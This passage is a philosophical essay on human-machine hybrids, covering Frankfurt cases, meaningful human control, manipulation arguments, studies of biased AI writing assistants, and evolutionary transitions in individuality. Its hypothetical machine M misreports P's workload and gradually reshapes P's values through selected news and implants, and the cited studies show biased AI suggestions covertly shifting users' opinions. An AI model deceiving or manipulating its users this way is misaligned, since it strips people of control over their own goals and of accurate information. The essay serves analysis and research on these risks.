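His reports are therefore good evidence in the first situation but nearly worthless in the second. In a hybrid where M both carries out P's decisions and tells P how they turned out, P's reports would be least reliable when M had the most opportunity to mislead P.

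Even perfectly reliable reports of this kind would show only that the result matched P's intention. To find out whether the device influenced that intention, researchers would have to compare P's choices with the device on and off, as Ruth's doctors did. If the choice changes, the device affects it, however free P feels. Meier and D'Sa would treat a choice that stays the same as unaffected by the stimulation, though they acknowledge that years of stimulation might change the brain in ways that switching off the device can't reverse.

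## Acting on one's own reasons without the power to do otherwise

Ruth's stimulator, while it was running, affected her choice of operation. A device could also stay idle and activate only if its user was about to make a choice its designer didn't want. The user could then never choose otherwise, but might still always choose for their own reasons. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969, mainly to find out what makes people morally responsible for their actions.

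### Frankfurt's argument

Nearly everyone once accepted that people are responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Frankfurt tried to refute this principle with a story about a man, Jones, and a schemer, Black. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) quotes a later version by John Martin Fischer, in which Black is a neurosurgeon who puts a device in Jones's brain while removing a tumour. The argument has five steps.

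1. Black wants Jones to vote Republican. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for the Democrat, the device will make him decide to vote Republican and do so.
2. Jones doesn't know about the device. He decides to vote Republican for his own reasons, so the device only monitors him.
3. Jones could not have voted or decided otherwise.
4. The device played no part in his decision. Without it, he would have voted the same way for the same reasons.
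5. Jones is therefore as responsible for his vote as he would have been without the device, and the principle is false.

To support the last step, Frankfurt compares two men who are threatened with something terrible unless they do what they have already decided to do. One panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear. The other would have given in too, but acts on his original decision. Only the first has an excuse, because the threat explains his action and not the other man's. Frankfurt concludes that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it only because they could not have done otherwise.

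Jones and the device form a composite in which the device has a power it never uses. This power is stronger than an ordinary veto because it imposes an outcome instead of leaving a default in place. Under the veto test, Black therefore governs through the device. He also governs under the original form of the explanation test, because Jones would still have voted Republican if he had preferred the Democrat, but would have voted for the Democrat if Black had wanted him to.

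That verdict is strange, because Jones voted for his own reasons. We could instead ask how Jones would have voted if his preferences had been different and the device had stayed idle, as it actually did. Jones's goals then govern the vote under the explanation test, although Black's still do under the veto test.

### How the device knows in time

Robert Kane and David Widerker object that the device needs a sign of what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he chooses one option and never before he chooses the other. If the sign guarantees the decision, earlier events have already fixed what Jones will decide, and many defenders of the principle will deny that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones can still decide the other way after the sign appears. Either way, Jones is not clearly both responsible and without an alternative. Cain (2014)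 reports that philosophers generally consider this the most pressing difficulty for examples that rely on a prior sign.

Fischer replies that even if Jones isn't responsible, the device can't be the reason, because it had no effect on him. Derk Pereboom uses a different kind of sign. In his example, Joe is thinking of claiming an illegal tax deduction, and he could decide against it only if a strong moral reason occurred to him first. A device would make him cheat if such a reason came to mind. No such reason occurs to him, and he cheats. Nothing guaranteed this decision, because a moral reason could have occurred to him at any moment, but the device would have prevented him from acting on it.

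David Hunt removes the sign altogether. He imagines that something has blocked the brain pathways to every decision except the one Jones makes, but that Jones never reaches the blocked pathways. Critics answer that a brain with only one open pathway may be no different from a brain whose decision is already determined. Lockie (2014), in *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases*, argues that Pereboom's examples fail as well, so the principle still has defenders.

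The dilemma matters less for a hybrid, because M doesn't have to predict what P will decide. M can wait for P's decision and then change the plan before the working day is over. P could then decide otherwise but could not get a different result. In the 17th century, John Locke described a similar case in which a man wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and gladly stays. The man could have decided to try to leave, though he would have failed.

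### Guidance control and regulative control

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, uses the example of a driver who turns right to explain what Jones has and what he lacks. In an ordinary car, the driver could have turned left instead. In a driving-school car with dual controls, the instructor might have steered right if the driver had shown any sign of going another way. As long as the instructor does nothing, the driver steers the same way in both cars. Fischer calls the control the driver has in both cases guidance control. Only the driver of the ordinary car also has regulative control, because that driver could have steered elsewhere. Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance control.

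He and Mark Ravizza developed this into a theory. A person has guidance control over an action if it comes from the person's own "moderately reasons-responsive" mechanism. The mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as deliberation or an overwhelming urge. To find out how responsive it is, we imagine that the person has sufficient reason to act differently, while keeping the kind of mechanism and the laws of nature the same.

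- Weak responsiveness: in at least one such situation, the person acts differently for that reason.
- Strong responsiveness: if there were sufficient reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it.
- Moderate responsiveness: the person recognises reasons in a minimally coherent pattern and would act on at least one of them.

Strong responsiveness is too strict a requirement, because it would excuse anyone who knows what they should do but is too weak-willed to do it. Someone who would stop work for a fever of 38 degrees but see no reason to stop at 39 is weakly responsive, since they respond to one reason, but the pattern of their responses makes no sense, so weak responsiveness is not enough.

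This theory justifies the change to the explanation test. Jones's vote came from his deliberation, and the device would have been a different mechanism. If we keep his deliberation and give him good enough reasons to vote for the Democrat, he does.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that this means the agent has taken responsibility for it. The agent must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame the agent for this, and must base these views appropriately on evidence. For example, someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the result. There is a further question about the mechanism's history, which is whether it can be someone's own if another party implanted it.

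### When M would overrule a short day

Suppose P decides to work 4 hours because it has plans for the evening. M would have raised any day shorter than 3 hours to 3, but does not need to intervene. P has guidance control over the 4-hour day, since P's own deliberation produced it and would have produced a different length if the reasons had been different. P also has regulative control over part of the range, because it could have worked 3 or 5 hours but not 2. If P had decided on 2, the hybrid would have worked 3, and M's intervention would have partly explained why.

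M's unused power can still affect which omissions P is responsible for. Suppose a friend blames P for not taking the day off to help with a house move. Fischer describes John, who sees a child drowning and walks on because he can't be bothered to help. Unknown to John, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer thinks John may be responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save it. Likewise, if M would have let P decide to take the day off and then overruled the decision, P is responsible for not trying to take the day off, but not for working that day.

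The answer may change if M would have intervened earlier. In Randolph Clarke's example, Sam forgets that he promised to babysit. A scientist would have kept him from remembering if he had been about to, but didn't have to. Clarke holds Sam responsible for not turning up, because nothing would have stopped him from going if he had remembered. So if M would have prevented P from even thinking of a day off, but never had to, Clarke's reasoning suggests that P has no excuse.

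### When both components contribute to the decision

We could set M's power aside in these examples because M never used it. We can't do this if M contributes to every decision. Suppose M reads P's messages and reports how much work there is, and P then sets the hours. M always reports at least 4 hours of work. One day there are only 2 hours of work, but M reports 4 and P works 4.

| Mechanism we keep | What we change | Hours worked |
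|---|---|---|
| P's deliberation | M reports 2 hours of work instead of 4 | 2 |
| P and M together | The actual work falls from 4 hours to 2 | 4 |

P's deliberation responds to what M reports, but P and M together don't respond when there is less work. The verdict therefore depends on where we draw the boundary of the mechanism. Fischer admits that it is difficult to give an explicit criterion for this and relies on cases where the answer seems clear, such as Jones and his idle device. The answer is not clear for P and M.

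A related problem arises even if we consider P alone. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) points out that someone may act against a reason they could not have recognised. We wouldn't hold them responsible, but Fischer and Ravizza's theory implies that we should if the person's deliberation responds well enough to other reasons. P is in this position when M hides how little work there is.

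The best boundary depends on the question. P's own deliberation is a sensible place to start if we want to know whether to blame P. But if we want to know whose goals govern the hybrid, we have to include M, because its reports helped determine the hours. P also can't have taken responsibility for this larger mechanism unless it knows that M selects what P hears.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw the wider boundary and treat a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They adapt Fischer and Ravizza's theory into two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control", which campaigners and governments were demanding over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it meant.

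- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person who helps to design or use the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

A system can give good results without meeting the tracking condition. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow. It gave the right answers on those photographs but would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

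Tracking is therefore stricter than guidance control when M is inside the system. On a day when P has good reason to work 4 hours, P has guidance control and the hybrid does what P wants. But if P had good reason to work 2 hours, the hybrid would work 3, so it doesn't track P's reasons for very short days. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that a system respond sufficiently to reasons, so someone still has to judge how much those reasons for very short days matter.

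Tracing can fail even when somebody understands the machine. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders may accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. No single person then meets both parts of the condition.

The definition also doesn't specify whose reasons the system should track. They could be a user's, a designer's or a legislator's, and they needn't be good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control over it. M could likewise be under meaningful human control because it tracks its developer's reasons for making P work longer. We can use the two conditions to establish that a person controls M, but not that this person is P.

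### Which reasons a system should track

The philosopher Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track reasons that really count for or against an action, rather than whatever motivates its user. But according to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), he also worries that some reasons, such as making the world better, may apply to everyone, so a system that tracks them isn't tracking any particular person's reasons. Baum and colleagues answer that many reasons come from a person's roles, as when a supervisor has duties to her students that other people don't have. They accept that this limits the theory to cases where someone occupies such a role.

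*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) points out that a person's reasons may not settle which option to choose, which is a problem for both tracking and tracing. If P's reasons supported 4 hours and 5 hours equally well, M could choose 5 every time without acting against them, and M's own goal would then determine the choice. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) adds that people often work out what they want while creating something with an AI. It proposes that the process should leave them room to form, test and revise their reasons, and that the AI's later output should change when their reasons do.

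Baum and colleagues apply tracking to AI agents that take many small actions. In their example, a research leader's AI secretary declines meetings, each time for a sensible reason such as a full diary. Over a week, a disproportionate share of the refusals goes to students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The secretary has followed the leader's immediate reasons but neglected her commitment to mentoring. Checking every refusal would defeat the purpose of having the secretary, so they recommend that the leader state her broader commitments in advance, set limits on what the secretary may do, and specify when it must ask her. She would then review the pattern of its decisions and revise these instructions. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this helps only if the agent responds to the instructions.

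Other writers have adapted the two conditions to machine-learning-based science and coding agents. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) uses tracing to judge authorship. It calls for philosophers who write with AI to document the process, so readers can see whether the result reflects a person's understanding and endorsement.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied drivers' experience of control in a simulator. The 24 participants steered a car together with an automated system that silently headed for a motorcyclist once in every trial. In one mode, the driver and the system both turned the wheel at the same time. In the other, the system gave up control whenever the driver pushed hard enough. Drivers kept a greater margin from the motorcyclist in the first mode. In the two modes combined,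 the more the driver and the system pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions.

George and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because the participants were all young adults from one university community. The ratings also measured only what drivers felt. The system couldn't have tracked their reasons, because it followed a pre-recorded path whatever they intended. Drivers may have felt understood only because they wanted to go where the system was already steering.

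## Goals implanted or reshaped by another party

Drivers in a simulator may happen to want to go where the system is already steering. But P could also want what M wants because M has changed P's wishes. Suppose M spends a year changing P's attitude to work until P longs for 10-hour days, and from then on M does exactly what P asks. P sets the target, can cancel any day's work, would get 4 hours if it asked for 4, and would win any dispute that arose with M. On any day after the change, P therefore governs under all four tests, yet the hybrid works the 10 hours that M wanted all along.

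Philosophers have studied this problem through stories about manipulation. Most of this work, like the work on Jones and Black, is about moral responsibility, but its arguments also bear on whose goals govern.

### Ann and Beth

*The Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (Matheson, 2018) retells Alfred Mele's example of two philosophers in the same department. Ann works tirelessly because of what she values. Beth is equally talented but enjoys other things more, so she does only as much work as she must. Their dean wants more from Beth and has psychologists find out what drives Ann. Neuroscientists then give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, when she thinks it over, fully endorses this way of life.

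Beth doesn't seem responsible for what she does next, at least at first. Incompatibilists use such cases to argue that nobody can be responsible in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future.

1. Beth is not responsible for what she does after the brainwashing.
2. Nothing relevant to responsibility distinguishes Beth from a person whom ordinary causes determine to act.
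3. So nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for their actions.

Compatibilists reject the conclusion, so they have to deny a premise. A hard-line reply denies the first premise, and a soft-line reply denies the second. Which reply a compatibilist gives in Beth's case depends on whether they think her past matters.

### Structural and historical views

Structural theories, of which Frankfurt's is the best known, consider only how a person's attitudes fit together when they act. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish that this desire didn't move him. For Frankfurt, people are responsible when they act on desires they wholeheartedly want to act on, as long as those desires fit the rest of their psychology. Beth meets this condition just as Ann does, so Frankfurt denies the first premise. He accepts that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be responsible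 for acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* quotes him as reasoning that "circumstances over which we have no control" shape all of us anyway.

Historical theories add a condition about how the attitudes arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the two views to two kinds of property. An object's weight doesn't depend on its past, but a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Historical compatibilists can deny the second premise, because most people's values weren't implanted overnight by a team of neuroscientists. They disagree about which histories are acceptable.

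- Mele proposed in 1995 that people don't hold a value autonomously if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their ability to assess and revise their values, and can't get rid of it as a result. He made an exception for people who arranged the bypassing themselves.
- John Christman originally required that the person approved of how the attitude developed, or would have approved, and that this approval didn't come from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness.
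- Fischer and Ravizza require people to have taken responsibility for the mechanism behind their actions.

Christman later asked instead whether people would feel alienated from an attitude if they reflected on how they came to have it. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) objects that the answer depends on their present attitudes, which a manipulator changes. Beth might be grateful to the dean, and P could read a full record of M's campaign and be glad of it.

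Fischer and Ravizza hold that people's moral responsibility depends partly on how they came to see themselves as open to praise and blame. Mele doubts this. He imagines Phil, who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight, and the next morning Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends. Few people would deny him credit just because the belief came from surgery. This suggests that an implanted attitude is a problem mainly when it changes what someone does.

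### Pereboom's four cases

Pereboom moves from manipulation to ordinary life in small steps. *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson, 2015) quotes his cases. In each one, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Plum endorses the desire he acts on, and it isn't irresistible. His deliberation responds to reasons, and moral reasons usually guide him when his selfish ones are weak.

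| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press buttons that control his reasoning as he deliberates |
| 2 | Neuroscientists created him and programmed him in advance |
| 3 | His home and community trained him before he was old enough to resist |
| 4 | He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world |

Pereboom holds that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1 and that no case differs from the next in a way that matters, so Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. He argues that the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determined the killing in every case. To answer the objection that Case 4 has no manipulator, Pereboom replaces the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by chance, and Plum seems no more responsible than before.

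His explanation is open to doubt. Mickelson (2017), in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will*, describes Mele's version of Case 2, in which the program has a tiny chance every few seconds of incapacitating Plum. It never does, but because it could, nothing determines that Plum will kill White. Plum still doesn't seem responsible, so determinism may not be what removes his responsibility.

Michael McKenna's hard-line reply starts from Case 4 and works back to Case 1. He argues that someone with an open mind about determinism has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in Case 4, and should suspend judgement. If the cases don't differ in any way that matters, that person should suspend judgement about Case 1 too. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, note that defenders of this reply often point to real people who changed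 radically without foreseeing or controlling it, such as some new parents and religious converts.

If the cases are alike, a verdict on the case at either end of the series also applies to the case at the other end, so the dispute is about which case we should judge first. McKenna has also suggested that manipulated people are responsible for their actions but not for the character behind them. P would then be responsible for working 10 hours, but not for being someone who wants to.

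Case 3 is awkward for historical theories because parents also shape a child's values without consent. A condition that excuses Beth because other people chose her values might excuse everyone. One answer is that upbringing helps to create the abilities that brainwashing bypasses, since a small child has few settled values and little ability to assess them. This separates Beth from most people, but some upbringings are closer to brainwashing. In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Garnett (2015) argues that a form of freedom he calls social autonomy explains what is wrong with both ordinary indoctrination and the more fanciful cases.

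### A designed zygote

In Mele's zygote argument, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She knows the state of her deterministic universe and its laws, so she can work out which arrangement of atoms in a zygote will grow into a person who brings the event about. She creates that zygote, and it becomes Ernie. Thirty years later Ernie, who is mentally healthy and has excellent self-control, thinks carefully and does what Diana intended.

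1. Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for anything.
2. The way his zygote came to exist doesn't differ significantly from the way a normal human zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. So no human who develops from a normal zygote in such a universe is responsible for anything.

A history condition like Mele's doesn't help here, because Diana finished her work before Ernie had any abilities to bypass. Mele suggests that compatibilists should deny the first premise, which means accepting that Ernie is responsible for something Diana planned before he was born.

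If they are right, a person can be responsible for an action even when someone else's goals govern it. Diana would have made a different zygote if she had wanted a different event, so her goal helps to explain what Ernie does even if he is fully responsible for it. A person might also lack responsibility when no other agent's goals govern what they do. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a kind woman whose values change overnight in an electromagnetic storm. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, and does. If Natalie isn't responsible, the reason can't be that another agent's goals govern her, since a storm has no goals.

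### Three ways to change what P wants

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, defends a more exact history condition. A person does not do something freely, and is not responsible for it, if all of the following are true:

1. For years, until manipulators intervened, the person's values ruled out even acquiring a desire to do such a thing.
2. The person was responsible for having those long-standing values.
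3. Very recent manipulation suddenly and radically transformed these values and made the action attractive. The person didn't consent to the manipulation and isn't responsible for it.
4. The new values either leave the person unable to do otherwise, in the sense in which Martin Luther said he could do no other, or are the only values that make doing otherwise possible. In the second case, they must also be radically unlike the old ones.

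The condition rules out one kind of past but doesn't require people to have a past. Mele leaves open whether a being that came into existence fully formed could be responsible for its first action. The condition also doesn't cover every victim of manipulation, so someone who doesn't meet all four clauses may still not be responsible. Mele imagines a badly behaved little boy whose values manipulators replace with kind ones while he sleeps. He thinks the boy deserves no credit for being kind the next morning, although the condition protects long-standing values and a small child has none.

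Suppose P has valued its evenings for years, is responsible for valuing them, and could not have wanted a 10-hour day. P might come to want one in any of three ways.

- Gradual persuasion: for two years M selects the news about work that P sees, and P slowly comes to like long days.
- Direct stimulation: M rewrites P's values through an implant in one night, without asking.
- Requested change: P wants to finish a book and asks M to make long days enjoyable.

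Mele's condition concerns responsibility. To find out whose goals govern, we can apply the explanation test to the change in what P wants and ask whether P would have come to want something different if M's objective had been, say, 6 hours.

| Change | Mele's condition | Explanation test applied to the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual persuasion | Not met, because the change isn't sudden | M governs if it chose the news to suit its objective |
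| Direct stimulation | Met, if P could now choose a short day only because of implanted values | M governs |
| Requested change | Not met, because P consented | P governs, unless M led P to ask |

A patient manipulator can therefore avoid Mele's condition. His 1995 version does not require speed, but it may not apply either, because selecting P's news limits P's evidence while leaving P able to assess its values. The explanation test can distinguish M from an honest adviser. If P's job really is at risk, an honest adviser will report this however many hours the adviser wants P to work, whereas M would have chosen different news if it had wanted P to work a 6-hour day.

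Parents also meet this test, since their hopes for their children affect what the children later want. But parents usually have much less control, because children meet other people and often don't come to want what their parents hoped. M could keep correcting P's wishes until they matched its objective, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room.

Consent to a change in one's goals doesn't justify it permanently. Weimer discusses Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She later decides that the addiction is too dangerous but can't get rid of her desire for heroin. Mele concludes that she developed the desire autonomously but no longer has it autonomously. Weimer adds a second addict who could quit if she decided to, but whose addiction stops her from ever thinking about it rationally. He argues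 that autonomy requires people to be able both to recognise when an attitude needs rethinking and to change it. P's request therefore justifies the change only as long as P can still reconsider it, for instance when the book is finished or P's health suffers.

### Experiments with biased writing assistants

People already form opinions while an AI suggests what to write. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant biased for or against social media. Their paragraphs took the assistant's side twice as often as those of people who wrote without AI, and when asked for their own opinion, they were also significantly more likely to share its view. This is close to the explanation test applied to P's wishes, because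 the experiment varied the assistant's position and measured what people came to believe.

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a study that used political questions, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes the study's two experiments, which had more than 2,500 participants. Some wrote a short essay alone, while others saw suggestions from an AI that the researchers had biased. If someone typed "In my view", the AI might complete the sentence with an argument against the death penalty.

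Participants then rated their position from 1 to 5. Those who had seen the biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who hadn't. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the AI's position.

About three-quarters of the participants who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and Scientific American reports that participants tended not to realise their views had changed. Warning participants about the AI's bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift.

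Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* attributes the shift to users in effect writing the biased views themselves, which can change what they believe. This explanation is incomplete if people who rejected every suggestion also changed their views. *Reactive Writers* (2026) identifies another process that could contribute. Writers with an opinionated assistant spend less time searching their memories for ideas and more time evaluating and developing the AI's. Even someone who rejects a suggestion has thought about it, so the assistant has some influence over which ideas the writer considers.

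Suggestions during writing changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, which is the result most relevant to closer coupling. An implant that offered ideas while P was still thinking might have an even larger effect. But the comparison doesn't show that closeness caused the difference, because suggestions also respond to what people write and can become part of their own text. All the influence came through text on a screen, and a shift of half a point is far smaller than what happened to Beth. Ratings collected after an essay can't show whether such shifts last, or whether they would add up over a year with M.

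Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, so that he knows the original idea is his. The same habit would give P a record of what it wanted before M had any influence that day, but M might still shape what P wants the next day. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy before seeing a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of trials when the AI disagreed and in 0.3% when it agreed. Interacting with the AI also made their own judgements more biased.

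## When parts become a single individual in evolution

If M keeps reshaping P's wishes while P keeps adjusting M, the two may end up wanting the same things, and it becomes unclear whether they are still two agents. Something similar has happened several times in evolution, when organisms that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger organism. Biologists call this a major transition in individuality.

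### Bodies and complex cells

Animals, plants and fungi descend from single-celled ancestors. In some of these ancestors, daughter cells stayed together after dividing, perhaps because a clump was harder for predators to eat. Cells in these clumps later evolved to do different jobs. A skin cell leaves no offspring of its own, but the body's eggs or sperm carry the same genes.

An earlier transition produced the complex cell, from which all these organisms are built. According to Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, two unrelated microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, formed an association. The archaeon gave rise to the cell's nucleus, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and has lost most of its genes.

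The biologist David Queller called transitions among relatives "fraternal" and transitions among unlike partners "egalitarian". The table is based on his 1997 comparison, which Queller and Strassmann reproduce in *What is an organism?*

| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Cells in a body | Nucleus and mitochondria |
| Parts | Alike and interchangeable | Different |
| Initial advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
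| Do some parts give up reproducing? | Yes | No |
| What limits conflict | Kinship | Mutual dependence |

A hybrid resembles an egalitarian transition because P and M are unrelated and have different abilities. "Egalitarian" means only that both partners still pass on their genes, and one may end up with more power than the other.

### What a transition requires

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who set out the theory in 1995, observed that after a transition the parts can reproduce only as part of the whole. Richard Michod described the change in terms of fitness, which is roughly an organism's success at leaving descendants. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* explains that the parts "export" their fitness to the whole, and selection then acts on the whole instead of on each part.

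West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, reduce the definition to two conditions: the parts depend on each other to reproduce, and they have very little conflict with each other. Division of labour usually produces the dependence, as parts become too specialised to do the rest of the work.

Neither low conflict nor mutual dependence is enough alone. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can still breed without the soldiers. *Melipona* bees depend on each other, but between 5% and 14% of individuals compete to become queens, which is a waste for the colony. Humans meet neither condition.

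### Selection within and between groups

A simple calculation shows what it means for selection to act on the whole. Suppose some cells, the producers, make a substance that helps every cell in their group, while cheats avoid the effort of making it. If *p* is the proportion of producers in a group, each producer leaves 5*p* offspring and each cheat leaves 5*p* + 1. There are two groups of 100 cells each, and half of the 200 cells are producers.

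Suppose the first group has 80 producers and 20 cheats, and the second has 20 producers and 80 cheats. In the first group, each producer leaves 4 offspring and each cheat leaves 5, for a total of 420. In the second, each producer leaves 1 and each cheat leaves 2, for a total of 180. The producers' share falls in both groups, from 80% to 76% in the first and from 20% to 11% in the second. But their share of the two groups combined rises from 50% to 57%, because the group with more producers grows faster.

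If the proportions inside each group had stayed the same, producers would make up (0.8 × 420 + 0.2 × 180)/600 = 62% of the cells. Selection between groups therefore added 12 percentage points, and selection within groups took away about 5. The table repeats the calculation for other ways of dividing the same cells into groups.

| Producers in each group | Effect between groups | Effect within groups | Producers afterwards |
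|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 0 | −8.3 | 41.7% |
| 80 and 20 | +12.0 | −5.3 | 56.7% |
| 100 and 0 | +33.3 | 0 | 83.3% |

In the last row, each group could have grown from a single cell. Its members are identical, so no cell can gain at another's expense, and a cell's genes spread only if its group does well. This fits the evidence West and colleagues review. Species became permanently multicellular only where daughter cells stay together after dividing. Some slime moulds instead form a body from cells of different lineages, and these species still have cheats and can live as single cells for many generations.

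Being identical can remove conflict between partners, but selection between groups can hold even different partners together. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) reports an experiment with two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. Researchers put a mixture into each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the mixtures and used each of the others to start two new ones. Green bacteria grew faster, so when the researchers chose the survivors at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to half red and half green, both strains survived.

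The bacteria could not reproduce as a pair, so the researchers did it for them. Rainey calls such outside support scaffolding. He expects that under continued selection the partners would evolve ways to stay together without it.

### Organisms by degrees

David Queller and Joan Strassmann define an organism by how its parts behave. They place groups on a grid with cooperation on one axis and conflict on the other.

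| | Less conflict | More conflict |
|---|---|---|
| More cooperation | Organisms: a honeybee colony, a cell and its mitochondria | Societies: human societies, legumes and the bacteria in their roots |
| Less cooperation | Simple groups: a clone of aphids, cattle egrets and buffalo | Competitors: lions and gazelles |

Cooperation and conflict among parts vary continuously, so being an organism is a matter of degree. *Beyond society* (2009) concludes that several features people associate with organisms aren't essential, including physical contact and belonging to one species. A honeybee colony qualifies as an organism even though its members fly separately.

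*Contextual organismality* objects that giving each group a single point on the grid treats the group as unchanging. A group's position can also depend on the activity. West and colleagues note that a colony of the ant *Formica exsecta* acts as one when it looks for food, but its queen and workers are in conflict over how many males and females to raise. Likewise, P and M belong among the organisms when no available day is longer than 4 hours, and among the societies when longer days become possible.

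### Unity of purpose

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that we can treat an organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to one overall goal. In evolutionary explanations, that goal is usually the organism's fitness. For example, a hare's hearing and long legs both help it escape foxes. If its legs had evolved to help foxes, we couldn't explain the hare's behaviour by asking what it was trying to achieve.

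Real organisms are not completely unified. Plants usually inherit their mitochondria through seeds, not pollen. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen can therefore spread if this makes the plant produce more seeds, even if the plant's nuclear genes lose more through the missing pollen than they gain through the extra seeds. According to *How many ways can you die?*, Okasha accepts that unity sometimes breaks down this way because a trait benefits a part, such as a gene. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, would judge the concept of an agent by how well it helps biologists predict what they find. On either view, a plant can count as an agent despite its missing pollen, as long as most of its traits serve the same end.

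### Did the mitochondrion lose?

Two agents could merge into one because one partner's goals came to govern both or because neither kept separate goals. The mitochondrion is a good test case because it was once a free-living organism.

The mitochondrion seems at first to have lost control to the nucleus. Rainey describes the nucleus as the cell's regulatory centre and the mitochondrion as "an energetic workhorse" under its control. Queller and Strassmann list rule by a "majority party" among the ways organisms resolve conflicts, and the nucleus fits that description because it holds nearly all the cell's genes.

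But the regulated partner benefits too. Mitochondria can't reproduce without the cell, and nuclear genes that starved their mitochondria would soon kill the cell they live in. Almost every complex cell has mitochondria, so the bacterium's descendants have multiplied enormously while controlling very little, which in Barry's terms is great success with little decisiveness.

It is less clear whether a mitochondrion still has a goal. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose testing a candidate by moving it elsewhere in its normal environment and seeing whether it can still maintain itself and reproduce. A honeybee colony passes, but a heart fails because it has to be connected in exactly the right way, so any goal belongs to the animal. A mitochondrion fails outside a cell, but inside one it doesn't need a fixed position to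 divide, so it may pass if we take the cell as its environment. Bourrat and Barron accept that the result depends on the environment, and count some stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome as candidates within the cell.

The plants without pollen suggest that the mitochondrion still has a separate interest, at least in the loose sense in which biologists ascribe goals to genes. That interest matters only where mitochondria and nuclear genes reach the next generation by different routes. In those cases, the mitochondrion can prevail over the nucleus. Where the routes are the same, what helps one helps the other, so the conflict test can't show which one governs.

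The merger therefore worked mainly by removing almost every way for one partner to gain by harming the other. The nucleus does most of the regulating, but the merger did not benefit it by harming its partner. In a hybrid, M could likewise run most of P's day while P still did well, provided that M could gain only when P did.

### The proposal for a human-AI individual

In September 2025 Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in *PNAS* that humans and AI could go through a transition of this kind. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), as people and AI come to depend on each other, they could form an integrated individual on which selection acts as a whole. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* adds that the outcome depends on how societies govern the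 process.

For this to happen, human-AI pairs would have to differ from one another, reproduce as pairs and pass their differences on. Rainey's 2023 paper describes a simple way to arrange this, through a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and copy its contents to a device for each of their children. The AI wouldn't need to enter anyone's genes. Rainey suggests copying from only one parent would probably work best, by analogy with mitochondria, which would be likely to cause harmful conflicts if inherited from both parents.

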